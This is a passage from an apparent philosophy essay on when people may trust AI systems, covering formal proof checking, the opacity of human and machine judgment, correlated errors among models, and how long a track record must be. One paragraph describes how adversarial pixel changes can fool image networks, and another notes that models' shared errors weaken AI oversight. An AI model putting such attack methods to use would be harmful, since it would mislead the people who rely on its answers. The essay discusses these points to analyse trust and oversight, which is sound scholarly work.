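Duede and Davey propose leaving the network opaque and checking its output. Sometimes people can do this directly, as when researchers used a language model to search for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three of the points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. The researchers had the model write short programs that generate such sets, scored the results and gave the model earlier programs to improve on, until one produced a set with 512 points.

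Nobody needs to know how the model came up with that program. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so checking the set means taking each of its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point isn't in the set. This would be tedious by hand, but a short program that anyone can read does it almost instantly.

When a proof is too long for a person to check, Duede and Davey suggest that the system that finds it should write it out in small steps in a formal language, and that a separate program should check them. The checker confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each step follows from earlier ones by a standard rule, such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". The checker works as a careful logic student would, and at any point a person could say what it was doing, for example testing whether modus ponens applied at step 15,435.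 It is as transparent as Appel and Haken's program, so people may believe its verdict on the same terms.

The system that found the proof then doesn't need to be credible. A proof that passes the check is just as good whether it came from a genius, a neural network that is usually wrong or a program designed to mislead. If the system reports a result but can't produce the proof, people have to judge it by its past successes.

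On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. It shows that a fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speed, which mathematicians call blow-up, when a smooth outside force acts on it. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, found the proof in 88 hours.

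The checker establishes that the theorem, as written in the formal language, follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people had in mind. For example, someone trying to prove blow-up could invent a flow that becomes infinitely fast at noon, put it into the equations and work out what force would make a fluid move that way. The flow would satisfy the equations because they chose the force to make it do so. But the force would normally have to become infinite at noon as well, which would make the proof worthless. The real problem is hard because the force must stay smooth the whole time. If the formal statement required this only before noon, the checker would accept the worthless proof.

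People who understand fluid equations still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the statement means what they think it does. They should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own. This is far less work than reading the proof, but the checker can't do it for them because it has no access to what they intended.

The wording matters even when nobody is cheating. Terence Tao's "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force, released that month by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. Someone who hears only that a computer has verified blow-up can't tell which of the two theorems it verified.

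Most questions outside mathematics have no such checker, and Duede and Davey leave open how far anything similar could work in science. A pharmacy's computer can check a prescription against a list of dangerous drug pairs. But people had to make that list by studying what happened to patients, because logic alone can't show that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together.

### Whether human minds are any more transparent

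Someone could object that we ask machines for a transparency we never ask of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often don't know why they made a decision, and they are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A bank manager who refuses a loan can give a reason, but the real cause may have been that the applicant was unshaven, and the manager may not know it.

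Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of transparency from machines as from people. We explain why someone took an umbrella by saying that they expected rain and wanted to stay dry, not by describing their neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think that an automated decision needs this sort of explanation, and that an account of the system's inner workings would be a poor substitute. Researchers whose work The Psychologist summarises also suggest that we overestimate how well we understand human decision-makers.

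The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that people sometimes invent their reasons but denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had picked it. Peters emphasizes that when researchers later offered the same pair again, people in such experiments chose the face they had defended. In a similar experiment about policies, people who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their own view still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

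Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. She therefore tends to act on that reason afterwards, even if it wasn't her real reason the first time. Machine explanations often come from a second program that analyzes the first program's decisions and estimates what drove them. Suppose a system that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the second program attributes its predictions to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will remain wrong until somebody notices, because it doesn't affect the system.

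Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, which seems right. But the recruiter's commitment helps the next applicant more than the one she has already rejected, who still has the wrong explanation. The contrast with machines is also less sharp for language models, which process their earlier answers in the same conversation and may stay consistent with them. This consistency may not carry over to other conversations, so another user may get a different answer and a different reason.

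Peters also argues that the opaque parts of an expert's judgment often have origins that give us reason to trust them. A doctor's hunch may come from rules that she learned consciously, practised under supervision and eventually applied without thinking, whereas a network finds its own correlations. Peters concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way as good rules, so the origin of a hunch is a reason to trust it only if the training was good.

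In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to suppose that machines are as transparent as people, but he objects that the two are opaque in different ways. He calls human opacity "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". Nobody knows exactly how a brain makes someone duck when a bat swings at their face, but it works the same way in nearly everyone and leads to nothing alarming. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers set, so the part that people can't see may contain things that no human mind would. Hill's extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips because someone told it to make them. His more ordinary example is that a system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas biased officials discriminate in familiar ways.

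Hill doesn't think being human matters in itself. If there were only one kind of AI, and it changed slowly and people had watched it for a long time, there might be no relevant difference between it and humans. And if new kinds of humans kept appearing, as varied and fast-changing as AI systems, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

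Uniformity is the part of Hill's argument that most helps in deciding what to believe. Human eyes are much alike, so what people have learned about some eyes also applies to a stranger's.

But, as Fricker said, human uniformity doesn't extend to subjects that take training. A single AI model may give millions of people answers from exactly the same weights. Its copies are more uniform than the members of any profession, and what testers learn about one copy applies to the others. Hill's point therefore seems to be a good reason to judge each AI system separately, and to judge it again when its developer changes it, but a weaker reason to think that people can't come to know any particular system well.

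### Deferring to opaque experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that this debate wrongly compares machines with ordinary people rather than with experts. We expect ordinary people to explain themselves in terms that most others can understand, but we don't expect this of experts. A family that leaves home before a hurricane would need years of training to follow the meteorologist's reasoning. Leaving is still reasonable, and it would be reckless to insist on understanding the forecast first.

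On Ross's view, people ask for transparency because they want to know whether a system deserves trust, and there are other ways to find that out. Patients trust doctors because medical schools and licensing boards test doctors and can strike off the bad ones, not because patients understand medicine themselves. Ross grants that we usually assume human experts care about the common good, but argues that our trust doesn't fundamentally depend on this. If it depends mainly on the institutions, similar ones could vouch for an opaque machine.

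Ross supports deferring to an opaque system only under certain conditions, which she adapts from those John Hardwig set for deferring to human experts. Bell uses her argument as his main example of treating a machine as if it were a human testifier. Ross requires that nobody has already done the task on the same scale, that no transparent system can practically do it, and that nobody can explain the opaque system in the time available. Where a decision could seriously help or harm people, the likely benefits must also outweigh both the harm if the system fails and the harm of not doing the task at all. Ross thinks many existing uses of opaque systems would fail these tests. She also wants people to stay involved, to weigh values and watch for bias.

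A doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient but not to other doctors, who can read the notes and say that the diagnosis doesn't follow. Nobody can check a neural network's reasoning this way. The analogy between doctors and neural networks therefore works well for patients but less well for the people who do the certifying.

This may matter less than it seems, because a licence, like a degree, is partly a substitute for a record of right answers, and people can compile such a record for a machine. But then trust in the machine is based on its record, as the egoist argued.

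Ross recognizes that AI lacks the kind of record that licensing boards have built over generations. She raises the possibility of counting time in epochs (complete passes through the training data), though she calls any solution highly speculative. Epochs are a poor substitute for that history, because extra passes may make a system better but give people no new evidence of this unless the system is also tested.

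Her other suggestion is to build several systems with different designs, train them on different data and see whether they give the same answer, much as patients ask for a second opinion. Agreement among the systems could be good evidence, provided they are independent in the way Zagzebski requires of people who agree.

Similarity does justify treating human and machine opacity differently in one respect. A stranger's brain is as opaque to the listener as a network is, but the listener can rely on people's long experience with human eyes and memories. People have no comparable experience with a new AI system, so it is fair to ask for more evidence about it, even on everyday matters.

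The advantage doesn't extend to knee surgery. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on their training and results, without requiring an explanation of how their judgment works. If an AI system had equally good results with the same kinds of patient, its opacity alone would not be a reason to refuse it. The hospital would still have good reason to ask whether the developer had changed the system since the results were collected.

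## Measured likeness between human and machine judgments

Foley and Zagzebski assume that human minds are much alike, and few people would dispute it. But researchers have to measure how alike people and an AI system are. Some compare how people and machines group things, and others give both the same questions and compare their mistakes. Their findings might reveal which features explain my reliability. This matters for BP2, on which anyone who shares those features is very probably reliable too.

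### Sorting things the same way

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. In one trial that *Centaur* (2024) reproduces, a participant saw a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, and picked the pug. One choice reveals little, but a database called THINGS holds 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made among 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

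Researchers can work out what a neural network would choose without asking it anything. The method in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) goes roughly like this:

1. Give the network a picture of each object and record the numbers in its last layer but one. Each picture becomes a list of numbers.
2. For each pair of pictures, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A higher total means that the network treats the pictures as more alike.
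3. Keep the pair with the highest total together. The remaining object is the network's odd one out.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 0) for the ladle, (2, 1) for the bottle and (0, 4) for the pug. The totals are 6 for ladle and bottle, 4 for bottle and pug, and 0 for ladle and pug, so the network also picks the pug as the odd one out. Researchers then count how often the network's choice matches the human one. Guessing would match a third of the time. The same approach works for words. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) had 1,322 raters judge which of two words was closer to a third, and compared the majority's choice with the one derived from a language model's internal numbers.

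Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 image networks. They reduced each network's similarities among 22,248 pictures to 50 dimensions, which are properties a picture can have to varying degrees, such as looking like food. Then they measured how often each dimension appeared in the other networks. When they showed people the pictures that scored highest on a dimension, the raters could find nothing in common among the pictures for 78% of the least shared dimensions, but for only 4% of the most shared. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting which object people would pick as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76.

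The likeness was modest in absolute terms. On average, a network matched the human choice 42% of the time when it used the more widely shared half of its dimensions, and 37% of the time when it used the other half. Still, networks with different designs and training pictures seem to arrive at some of the categories that people use.

This similarity doesn't make AI systems reliable. Mahner and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.04, across 101 networks) between how widely shared a network's dimensions were and its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a picture. Human-like choices and accuracy could still be related in some other way. But the odd-one-out task has no right answers, so agreement on it can't show that anyone is right. Shown a packet of ibuprofen, a packet of paracetamol and a thermometer, a patient, a pharmacist and a language model would probably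 all pick the thermometer. The patient would still not know which of the two painkillers, alike in most ways, is dangerous with warfarin.

A machine can match people very closely without being any more accurate. Marcel Binz and colleagues further trained a language model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including 2.6 million odd-one-out choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports that the resulting model, Centaur, predicts the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models do. But they trained Centaur to give the participant's answer, whether or not it was right. If most people get a trick question wrong, a Centaur that predicted people perfectly would give the wrong answer too. Its likeness to people is a good reason to consult it about what people will choose, but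 not about medical questions such as those involving warfarin.

People and models can also reach the same answer for different reasons. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. Even when the models reached similar conclusions to people, they justified them by patterns in language, whereas people drew on outside facts and past events. He concludes that models correlate rather than judge. The justifications are fairly weak evidence for this, because the experiment with the swapped photographs showed that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, and the same could be true of models. But if their reasons do differ, their answers may differ in another case. For example, a website that copies the style of a good newspaper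 would fool a judge who goes by wording, but might not fool a reader who remembers that the site invented a story last month.

### Getting the same things wrong

Questions with known answers allow a more useful comparison, because researchers can check whether a person and a machine fail on the same ones. It isn't enough to count how often they are both right or both wrong. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time will mostly be right together even if they have nothing else in common. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and two colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this, error consistency, and used it to compare image networks with people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula:

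error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions that the judges both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. The measure is 0 if observed and expected agreement are equal, 1 if the judges fail on exactly the same questions, and negative if observed agreement is lower than expected.

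Suppose a pharmacist and a language model each answer 90% of a long list of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 0.82. If observed agreement is also 0.82, error consistency is 0.

If both are wrong on the same 5% of the questions, each is wrong alone on another 5%, and both are right on the remaining 85%. Observed agreement is then 0.90, and error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

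| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 94.4% | 90% |

The last row matters most to a patient who asks both. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who are both wrong give the same answer. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 questions out of 100 and are right on 81 of those, or 98.8%. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90 and are right on 85, or 94.4%. If they share all their errors, the second opinion adds nothing.

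If the model fails where pharmacists fail, people can use what they know about pharmacists to expect it to do well on common drugs and worse on rare ones. The similarity argument relies on this kind of inference. But a patient who then checks the model's answer with a pharmacist gains little, because the pharmacist will tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors are independent, the pharmacist's agreement is excellent evidence that the answer is right, but the patient can't use knowledge of pharmacists to guess where the model goes wrong. Error consistency measures where errors fall, not how many there are, and the model is right 90% of the time in all three columns.

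The measure also counts two judges as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Two wrong answers can't differ on a yes-or-no question but often do when there are ten options, so Goel and colleagues designed a variant that accounts for which option each model chose and the probability it gave to each option. The measure is less reliable with small samples. If the pharmacist and the model had answered only a hundred questions, one fewer shared error would lower the result from 0.44 to 0.33. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates margins of error for such results and concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real but that the measure is too unstable to rank the machines.

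### Whether machines miss what people miss

Networks and people share some errors on distorted pictures, but far from all. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45, so the middle column of the table shows roughly the greatest similarity between people and networks on that test.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined how this likeness changes as pictures get harder to recognise. Their data came from people and networks that had sorted blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures into 16 categories. The researchers graded the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, and set aside the pictures on which people could only guess. On the rest, people shared more errors with one another than with almost any network, and no network came close to the agreement between people.

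The networks that most resembled people were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, but the resemblance depended on how distorted the pictures were. Their errors were fairly similar to people's when the distortion was mild. On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Tests on mildly distorted pictures alone would not have revealed the drop. This is a problem for Bell's default, because a relevant difference between people and machines may appear only when conditions get worse.

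These findings support Foley's argument where it is most plausible. Whether one person misread a distorted picture predicted another person's response better than it predicted any network's. A blind user who knew nothing else would have a better reason to rely on a stranger's eyes than on a network.

Language models look more like people in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios to complete. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant chooses how the soup's temperature changes. People and models both did well. When the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to answer that it would get colder. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, which suggests the errors weren't just carelessness.

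People got 71% of the answers right. Of all the models, gemma-4-12b matched them best, with results on each type of question that correlated with theirs at 0.89, but it got only 61% right. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 got 87% and 90% right but matched the pattern of human answers less well. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that is wrong on 10% of the questions can share at most about a third of the errors of people who are wrong on 29%. An argument from similarity therefore gives the least support for trusting a machine when the machine is more accurate than people.

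Two judges can also make the same kinds of mistake on different questions. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took thousands of wrong answers from people and from two openly available models, searched for a short program that would produce each one, and found programs for about half.

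People and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to adopt rules that were simpler than the correct one or fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. People's most frequent mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which worked for the first two examples but not the third.

But people and the models found different puzzles hard. Across 400 puzzles, the success rates of people and of each model correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34. The correlations among the models were 0.49 to 0.82, though some of these compared the same model at different settings. Someone who knows how people go wrong on these puzzles could guess fairly well what a model's mistake will look like, but much less well which puzzles the model will get wrong.

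Questions that are hard for people still tend to be harder for machines. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) collected three human answers to each of 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. *Advocaat*, for instance, is a lawyer, an egg-based drink and the surname of a football coach. Human scores ranged from 49.5% to 61%, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8%. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people got wrong, which implies that it solved about 93% of the others and failed about four times as often on the puzzles that people couldn't do. But models also miss some questions that most people get right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

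### Whether machines miss what other machines miss

How much Ross's second opinion from several AI systems is worth depends on how many errors the systems share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. Chance may be too low a standard of comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as machines. In forecasting, the models' errors can be compared with those of people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts correlated at 0.77 on average. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

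Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same.

The trend appears to hold for recent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two equally accurate judges, the correlation between their errors equals their error consistency, so these models were more alike than the pharmacist and the model who shared half their errors. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, an answer they both give is right about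 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

Hossain and colleagues also express the loss as a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have errors that correlate at ρ on average, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In a group of ten smaller judges (five models, each with two styles of instruction) the correlation was 0.21, so the ten counted for about three and a half. The three leading models counted for about 1.4. Adding weaker models made a panel more independent, because their errors hardly correlated with those of the leading models. But it didn't make the majority more accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), since the weaker models were often wrong.

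Sometimes a vote is worse than asking one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on a test of Colombian law, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told which model it was without the answer key. Unanimous answers can also be wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

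Nobody has established why models share so many errors. Hossain and colleagues tested whether further training on human-style preferences would make the errors of three small models more alike, and it didn't. Another possible explanation is that developers train their models on much the same text. If so, the models now sold may be too similar to provide the test Ross had in mind.

The overlap also varies with the task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on long programming jobs in unfamiliar code correlated at only 0.42. On 14 of the jobs they differed by 40 points or more, with each model ahead on some. Scores on such jobs vary from one attempt to the next, which would lower the correlation somewhat. But a team that had both models check the same code would probably gain more from the second opinion than a patient who asked two chatbots about drugs.

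### Easy things that machines get wrong

Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do graduate mathematics can almost certainly count the loops in a tangled line, so nobody bothers to test it. The same inference isn't safe for machines. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results for six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, which included counting tangled loops and separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did very well on tests of reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but these results date from July 2026, just two months before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof.

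Researchers call this kind of profile jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence and areas of high error, and points out that a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use if people can't tell where it makes errors. AI has many such weak areas in the physical world. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

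People's abilities are uneven too, but most of us know from long experience which ones go together and which don't. Surgical skill is no evidence of good driving, but it is very good evidence that someone can tell a left knee from a right one. If a new AI system showed surgical skill, we couldn't assume even that it could tell the knees apart.

An attacker who can calculate how a network's answer depends on each pixel can change thousands of pixels slightly, each in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. To a person, the picture looks much the same. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) finds that these changes are about as large as those made by cropping a picture by two pixels and resizing it, which are small but not quite invisible. Such attacks work because the network's answer depends on details that people ignore. When nobody is attacking,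 those details may go with the right answer nearly all the time, just as sand and sea went with dogs in the earlier beach example. The user then sees a long run of correct answers and has no sign that the network reached them in an unfamiliar way.

Optical illusions show the same thing without an attacker. In a famous one, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If someone redraws it so that one line really is longer, a model may still answer that they are equal, because that is the answer in books on illusions. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, describe this as recalling memorised facts instead of perceiving. They weakened the misleading parts of the pictures, for example by extracting edges or drawing reference lines, and told the model how to compare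 what it saw. With this help, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90% of 630 pictures right.

Without such help, the gap can be wide. On the illusions and visual oddities in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), people averaged 93.3%, at least 24 points more than any model. Yet a model that received only the questions, without the pictures, answered 88% of the motion-illusion questions correctly, presumably because anyone who knows about such illusions can guess that the picture isn't really moving. So a model's correct answer about a picture doesn't show that it used the picture. When a passer-by describes a picture correctly, we can usually assume they have looked at it.

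### Features that could support BP2

In image networks, sorting objects as people do had no visible connection with accuracy, so on that evidence it isn't one of the features that BP2 needs. Making the same mistakes as people isn't one either. At best, it would show that the machine is about as good as we are, and the most human-like model in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment did worse than people.

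Effort is a better candidate. LeGris and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, at three settings that control how much it reasons before answering. It solved 25% of the puzzles at the lowest setting, 51% at the middle and 72% at the highest, and its wrong rules became less oversimplified as effort increased. People also tend to do better on puzzles when they try harder, which is part of the reason Zagzebski gives for trusting conscientious people. A user can often see how much effort a system is set to make without knowing whether its answer is right. The same is true of fluency, but effort is much more closely connected with accuracy.

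Effort is still a limited guide to the quality of a system's judgment. The models that failed to count tangled loops were running at their highest settings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added an irrelevant passage to the questions in a graduate economics exam. Models that reason by default were more accurate than the others, but the passage reduced their accuracy by as much. The passage might have distracted students too. More effort seems to help a system that already has roughly the right abilities for the task, but a user can't tell from the effort whether it has them.

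The features that predict similar errors between models are easier to identify. Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors if they came from the same company, shared a basic design or were similar in size. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Testers who have studied one model's mistakes about drug interactions therefore have some idea of what to look for in closely related models. But this is an inference from one machine to another, and BP2 requires one from a person to a machine.

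All these researchers needed an answer key. Someone reflecting on how minds work might have guessed that effort and similar sorting both matter, but only the scores show that the guess about effort was better. Still, a feature that explains a good record can be more useful than the record alone, because it gives people a reason to expect similar results on questions nobody has checked yet.

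## What a track record can support on its own

Perhaps a track record is enough, and the patient doesn't need a feature that explains why an AI system is reliable. People believe bathroom scales and weather forecasts without comparing either to themselves, because both have usually been right before. Likewise, if a system has answered questions about drugs correctly often enough, the patient may believe its next answer, whatever produced it. The egoist already reasons this way about doctors. Defenders of this view still have to explain how many right answers are enough, and what makes the patient's question one that the record covers.

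### Authority from reliability

Zagzebski bases general trust in other people on similarity, but she has a different test for authorities, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Under her test, another person's belief is authoritative for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get a true belief, and avoid a false one, by believing what that person believes than by working the matter out myself. The authority doesn't have to be like me, and she argues that even an egoist should accept the test. She says that a GPS navigation system can have authority too, though of a weaker kind, because trust between the two parties is essential to a person's authority.

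Rico Hauswald therefore goes only a little further when he extends epistemic authority to AI systems. He points out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs. Bell objected that Hauswald's definition would make tree rings authorities. Zagzebski's remark about GPS suggests that she could accept tree rings as an authority of the weaker kind. As Bell complains, "authority" would then mean little more than "reliable source", but that makes no difference to a patient who wants to know what to believe about ibuprofen.

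*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority, which must be in a substantially better position than the other person on the subject, and able and prepared to help. This excludes tree rings, because a tree isn't prepared to help. Some accurate AI systems might fail the same condition. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that estimates people's risk of many illnesses, which an insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. A customer may reasonably distrust it even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer would profit from overestimates. A good record could show that the estimates aren't too high, but the system would still be used for the insurer's benefit, not the customer's.

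*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate prediction makes an AI system an expert, and it opposes the idea that people must therefore rely on it. Expertise may well require more than accuracy. A pharmacist can advise someone who has already taken the wrong tablet, while a printed list of dangerous drug pairs can't. But patients are right to believe the list even though it isn't an expert.

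In practice, a source can also pass Zagzebski's test too easily. Suppose a patient could only guess at yes-or-no questions about drugs. A system that got ten out of ten right would almost certainly be better than guessing. But a system that is wrong one time in ten could easily get the same score, and one error in ten is a lot when a mistake can cause serious bleeding. The patient can also phone a pharmacist, so the system should be compared with the best source the patient can reach.

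### Whether a reliable source should replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on a matter rather than be added to them, which philosophers call preemption. Raz argued for it with the example of a financial adviser who is better than I am at deciding when to sell shares. If I sometimes overrule the adviser, my results over the years will be worse than if I always follow the advice. Lange calls the view AI preemptionism when it is applied to machines. The argument suits machines well because it depends only on who has the better record.

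Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions about drugs, a nurse is right on 70, and their errors are independent. Then they disagree on 34 questions, of which the system is right on 27 and the nurse on 7. If the nurse always follows the system, she scores 90. If she overrules it on 10 of the 34 just because she feels confident, she will be right on only about 2 of the 10, and her score will fall to about 84.

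This assumes that she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose that in 4 of the 34 she knows something the system doesn't, such as that the patient has a stomach ulcer, and that she is right in 3 of those 4. If she overrules the system in those 4 cases and follows it everywhere else, she scores 92. That favours the rival total evidence view, on which the source's answer is a weighty reason that people should combine with their own reasons, but only for people who can recognise such cases.

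Arnon Keren accepts preemption but doubts that Raz's argument supports it for beliefs. An investor must either sell the shares or keep them, but a thinker can also suspend judgment, which avoids error but means missing a truth. Whether to suspend judgment depends on how bad errors are. Where the nurse and the system disagree, believing the system gives her 27 true beliefs and 7 false ones. If a false belief does more than about four times as much harm as a true one does good, as it may well with warfarin, she should suspend judgment on all 34 questions and ask somebody else.

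Zagzebski replies that the authority can also declare the evidence inconclusive, and that someone who suspends judgment whenever the authority does will still have the better record. This is a good answer if the source knows when it is unsure and admits it. Language models don't always do so, so Keren's point has more force for them than for a careful doctor.

Lange rejects AI preemptionism because he thinks AI makes the known dangers of deference worse. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. If software also selects what people read, they may never see the signs that would make them doubt it. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has no reasons left at all. (Language models do give reasons, though not necessarily the ones that produced the answer.)

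He proposes that people defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

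Lange calls this a total evidence view. But the user defers if none of the conditions holds, so in practice it is close to preemption with exceptions. That seems sensible, and the nurse who scores 92 follows a rule of this kind. Lange also hopes that watching for exceptions will stop experts from losing their skills. The track record depends on those skills, since somebody has to be able to mark the system's answers. Lange thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference, and that narrow tools for reading medical images come closest if they have been through rigorous clinical validation.

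### How many right answers it takes

If a system gets a proportion *p* of all questions wrong and its errors are independent, its chance of answering *n* questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often use 5% as a threshold, and for small error rates this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a system answers *n* test questions without a mistake, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/*n*.

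| Questions answered without a mistake | Error rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single mistake in 300 questions raises the upper limit on the system's error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 95% describes the test, not the particular system. A system that is wrong 1% of the time will answer 300 questions without a mistake in about 5% of attempts. This matters when people choose a system by its score. If a hundred companies each enter a system that is wrong 1% of the time, about five of the systems will get perfect scores, and a hospital that buys one of those five will have a system no better than the other 95.

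The calculation also requires the questions to be separate trials. A test of 300 questions might consist of thirty questions in ten wordings each. If the system always gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, testers have only thirty trials, and a perfect score supports an upper limit of about 10% on the error rate.

A track record has to be much longer when mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that asks a system 30,000 questions a year gets about 300 wrong answers if the error rate is 1%. To support an error rate of 0.01%, pharmacists would have to check 30,000 answers and find no mistakes, which would take 300 working days at a hundred answers a day.

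### When the mix of questions changes

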